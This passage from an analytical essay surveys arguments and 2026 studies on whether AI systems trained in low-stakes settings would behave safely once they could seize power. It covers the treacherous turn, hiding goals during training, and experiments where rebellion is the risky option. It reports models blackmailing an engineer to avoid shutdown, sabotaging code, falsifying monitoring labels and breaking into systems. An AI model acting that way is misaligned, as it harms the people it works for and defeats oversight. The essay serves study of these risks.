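Let *U* be what the AI maximises (smiles), and *V* the true value to people, with zero meaning that nobody ran the AI at all. Let Π₁ be the few policies open to the AI at first and Π₂ the many open to it later. In simplified notation, the problem arises when

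*V*(the policy in Π₁ with the highest *U*) > 0

*V*(the policy in Π₂ with the highest *U*) < 0

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "more options, more problems" for what can go wrong when an AI system has far more options than it had in training. He expects the problem to get worse as options multiply, because the option with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high.

That effect alone doesn't produce a disaster. Suppose the true values of the options and the errors in their scores are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of ten options will on average be about 1.1 better than a typical option, and its score will be 1.1 too high. The best-scoring of 1,000 will be about 2.3 better, with a score 2.3 too high. The outcome improves even though the error doubles. More options make things worse only if some of the new ones combine a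 very high score with a terrible true value, as heroin does here. Whether real AI systems will meet many options like that is an empirical question, and the fable isn't evidence either way.

Yudkowsky also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI realises that its goals differ from its programmers' and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. The philosopher John Danaher objected that, if this is possible, no amount of evidence could rule out a later betrayal. In *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky agrees that no amount of evidence from the short-term results of an AI's outward behaviour could rule it out. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't tell you whether to trust them, because an honest person and a con man would both hand them over. Yudkowsky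 thinks better evidence might come from monitoring an AI's thoughts for the first sign of an intention to hide them.

The con man analogy illustrates well why tests of this kind can fail, but it assumes an AI that plans over long periods and understands its testers. The semi-formal version assumes that an AI's behaviour is coherent enough to describe as maximising a single quantity, which may not be a very good description of today's language models.

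### Opportunity as a distribution shift

A sceptic might argue that AI systems usually behave in deployment much as they did in training if the two are similar, and that one extra opportunity is a small difference. People on AI safety forums reply that a real chance to seize power is itself a distribution shift, however familiar everything else looks. Other things would probably have changed too. For example, a model trained on ordinary programming might by then be running experiments in a huge data centre, using discoveries that other copies of it had just made.

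Another objection is that the difference between training and deployment matters only if we already suspect the system of scheming. Forum writers answer with the example of a program that learns to spot tanks from photographs. If every photograph of a tank was taken by day and every photograph without one by night, an engineer should worry that the program has learned to detect daylight, even with no sign yet that it has. This seems right, but it justifies only concern and doesn't show how likely the program is to have learned the wrong rule.

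Developers may also keep training a model after release, which would let them correct bad behaviour as new options appear. How well this works depends on whether training keeps up with the new options and whether the first serious mistake is small enough to learn from.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* to mean situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers have to train and test on safe inputs and hope that good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes", because nobody can try again after losing control completely.

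Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon without being able to rehearse the whole mission. The AI also doesn't need to behave safely on every imaginable dangerous input, only on those it actually meets.

The example of Bob is more comforting than it should be, because Bob is human and we have long experience of people who could have killed their friends and didn't. We have no such record for AI systems with real power.

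Carlsmith adds that developers may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour is good, or to produce good behaviour reliably even when they can recognise it. They may lack enough safe test cases, the AI may be working against them, and its internal processes are hard to understand. Safe tests also become scarcer as AI improves. A system that is very good at hacking, for example, has dangerous options on almost any ordinary computer.

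His main practical suggestion is to study similar transitions where mistakes would do little harm. Developers could move a model from one set of safe situations to another, measure what carries over, and build a science of how AI behaviour generalises. They would still need to explain why the final move, from safe situations to dangerous ones, resembles the earlier moves.

### Why a goal might grow with the opportunities

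A model that has learned only narrow habits may do nothing remarkable with new options. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that highly capable systems will probably learn broader goals that extend to longer time spans, larger ambitions and strategies not seen in training. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

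They also suggest where a bad goal might come from. Many real tasks require money, data or access, so training may repeatedly reward a model for acquiring resources until it seeks them for their own sake. The key-collecting agents made the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the goal is wrong, a better understanding of the world only makes the system better at pursuing it.

On their account, a system with a broad and harmful goal would have reason to behave well in training, since this would earn trust and keep developers from changing the goal. It would then need to notice when training was over. Ngo and colleagues tested a small part of this by asking GPT-4 whether news articles could have been in its training data. GPT-4 was right every time, apparently by recognising events too recent for it to have read about.

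The GPT-4 result shows that a model can detect one kind of change, but it doesn't show that a model would use this ability to hide anything. Ngo and colleagues describe their concepts as abstract and call for experiments. Broad generalisation is also dangerous only if the model has generalised the wrong thing. If obedience can spread from English to French, as in the earlier example, a refusal to harm people might spread from small opportunities to large ones.

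### The analogy with human appetite

When Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game, he compared it to human evolution. Our ancestors lived where calories were scarce, so craving calories helped them survive and have children. Calories are now plentiful in much of the world, but the craving remains, sometimes strongly enough to damage health and fertility. In the game, keys correspond to calories and chests to children.

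The comparison with human evolution is appealing because it involves a real optimisation process, real abundance and a capable agent that still pursues the proxy. But the biology is less settled than the comparison implies. For example, the role of thrifty genes is disputed. Modern conditions also haven't clearly been a failure by the standard of natural selection, since the human population has grown to more than eight billion, although birth rates are now low in many of the richest countries.

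Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes the more basic objection that natural selection and gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's weights, differ too much for us to predict the results of one from the results of the other. Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain with certain rewards, and the brain then does most of its own learning. Gradient descent adjusts the network directly, in small steps, according to what the network did.

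Pope's objection also changes how we should read the ice cream example. A person who loves ice cream grew up with it, found it rewarding and learned to want more, unlike an ancestral human who learned what to want on the savannah and was then moved to a city. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer who rewarded a model for bad behaviour and then got more of it. A finished model with frozen weights doesn't learn this way after release.

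In this form, the objection is persuasive against using evolution to predict how often or how badly AI systems will go wrong. It doesn't defeat the narrower point that scarcity can hide the difference between a goal and a proxy, because the keys-and-chests agents were trained by gradient descent and still pursued the proxy instead of the goal. The game is therefore better evidence for that point than the appetite it was meant to resemble.

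### From $100 to astronomical stakes

The most direct experiment so far concerns gambling. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. A cautious AI with bad goals might prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a small chance of taking over the world. But developers can only afford to train with small prizes, and safety depends on what the AI does when the prize is enormous.

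The target in these experiments is an agent whose satisfaction with *x* dollars is

*u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−0.01*x*)

This curve flattens quickly, so money beyond the first few hundred dollars adds almost nothing. The table gives the guaranteed sum that each kind of agent would value as much as the gamble.

| Gamble | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $38 |
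| 50% chance of $1 million | $500,000 | $69 |
| 90% chance of $1 million | $900,000 | $230 |

This agent values a 50% chance of any prize, however large, at less than $70, so it would cost very little to pay it more than it expects rebellion to be worth.

Training on small prizes can't guarantee this result. A second agent could have a curve that is identical up to $100 but then continues as a straight line. If no training gamble pays more than $100, the two agents make the same choices in training. But if they are later offered either a certain $100 or a 1% chance of $1 million, the first takes the $100 and the second gambles. This is a simple case of the lack-of-opportunity argument, and researchers can test which agent a model more closely resembles.

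In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The safe option represented cooperating with humans, and the risky one rebelling.

| Training on small prizes | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
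|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, some with tied options | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Four other models, from three families, gave similar results. Much of the caution therefore carried over to stakes that training never included, which counts against the strongest version of the lack-of-opportunity argument. But even the best-trained model chose to rebel about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

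The jump in stakes may also be smaller than it looks. To a language model, a prize with 70 zeros is still a number in a familiar kind of question, much as step 150,000 was familiar to the hopping robot. A real opportunity to rebel wouldn't come as a list of options with stated odds. Since the money is imaginary, researchers could also train a model directly on astronomical prizes, which would help show how much of the remaining rebellion is due to the change in stakes.

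### When the question changes shape

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether such caution persists when the format changes. They hid the decision inside a larger task, made the model act through a tool, replaced percentages with words like "likely", or asked it to divide a budget freely. Versions of two Qwen models trained on the original menus chose correctly only 46% to 57% of the time across these tests. When asked to divide a budget, they often put all of it on the gamble.

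Dhoot and colleagues also tried another kind of training. They wrote a short description of a cautious character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave it to a copy of the model. They trained a second copy to respond the same way without the description. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time in the new formats, though neither had trained on the original menus.

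This is encouraging evidence that a general disposition can generalise further than practised answers, but there are reasons for caution. On two Gemma models, the menu-trained versions did as well or better. The 90% and 95% figures are for the best of twelve descriptions. The character training used situations with varied stakes, so it wasn't a pure test of moving from low stakes to high. As a side effect, the training made all four models favour immediate rewards more. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have taken.

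Models may also respond to higher stakes without any special training. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with even odds of paying 50% more or 50% less than its average payout. As they raised that average from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Claude Opus 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 5% to 15%. The share rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

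These shifts are towards caution, the opposite of the concern in the lack-of-opportunity argument. But they confirm that low-stakes tests can mislead, since anyone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on small bets would have concluded that it was indifferent to risk. They also suggest that Qwen3-8B may be a poor stand-in for stronger models, because its choices don't change with the size of a prize the way theirs do.

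Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, so their results provide little evidence about long shots with enormous prizes. They also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. Most models became more cautious in at least some cases when told that the winnings would determine how much computing power an AI got or how much money a person got, but no one actually received anything.

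### How far alignment training carries

Risk aversion is only one disposition, and a rather artificial one. Developers also want honesty and respect for human oversight to carry over.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a test that places models in fictional ethical dilemmas, including one where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained older Claude models to advise users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The models' own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though in training the users had faced the temptation and the models had only given advice. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

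Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this test, while Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. The move from giving advice to resisting temptation is a more meaningful change of situation than making a prize much larger, but both situations are still only text, with no real engineer to blackmail.

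How far good behaviour carries over seems to depend on the training. Kutasov and colleagues found that it carried over with one kind of training but mostly didn't with another, and Dhoot and colleagues found a similar difference in their Qwen models. In both studies, training that resembled the test produced good scores, but these partly depended on the form of the question.

Later training may also wear good behaviour away. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that improved the alignment of other models, but Anthropic didn't test whether the gains survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Models that work for long periods usually need a lot of this training. In July 2026 Anthropic also published case studies of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI.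 A perfect score on blackmail therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of misconduct elsewhere in the industry.

The best evidence about real opportunities comes from accidents, such as the Claude models' break-ins at three organisations. Safety training didn't prevent the break-ins, but the models had apparently mistaken real systems for an exercise, so the cause may have been a misunderstanding of the situation rather than bad goals.
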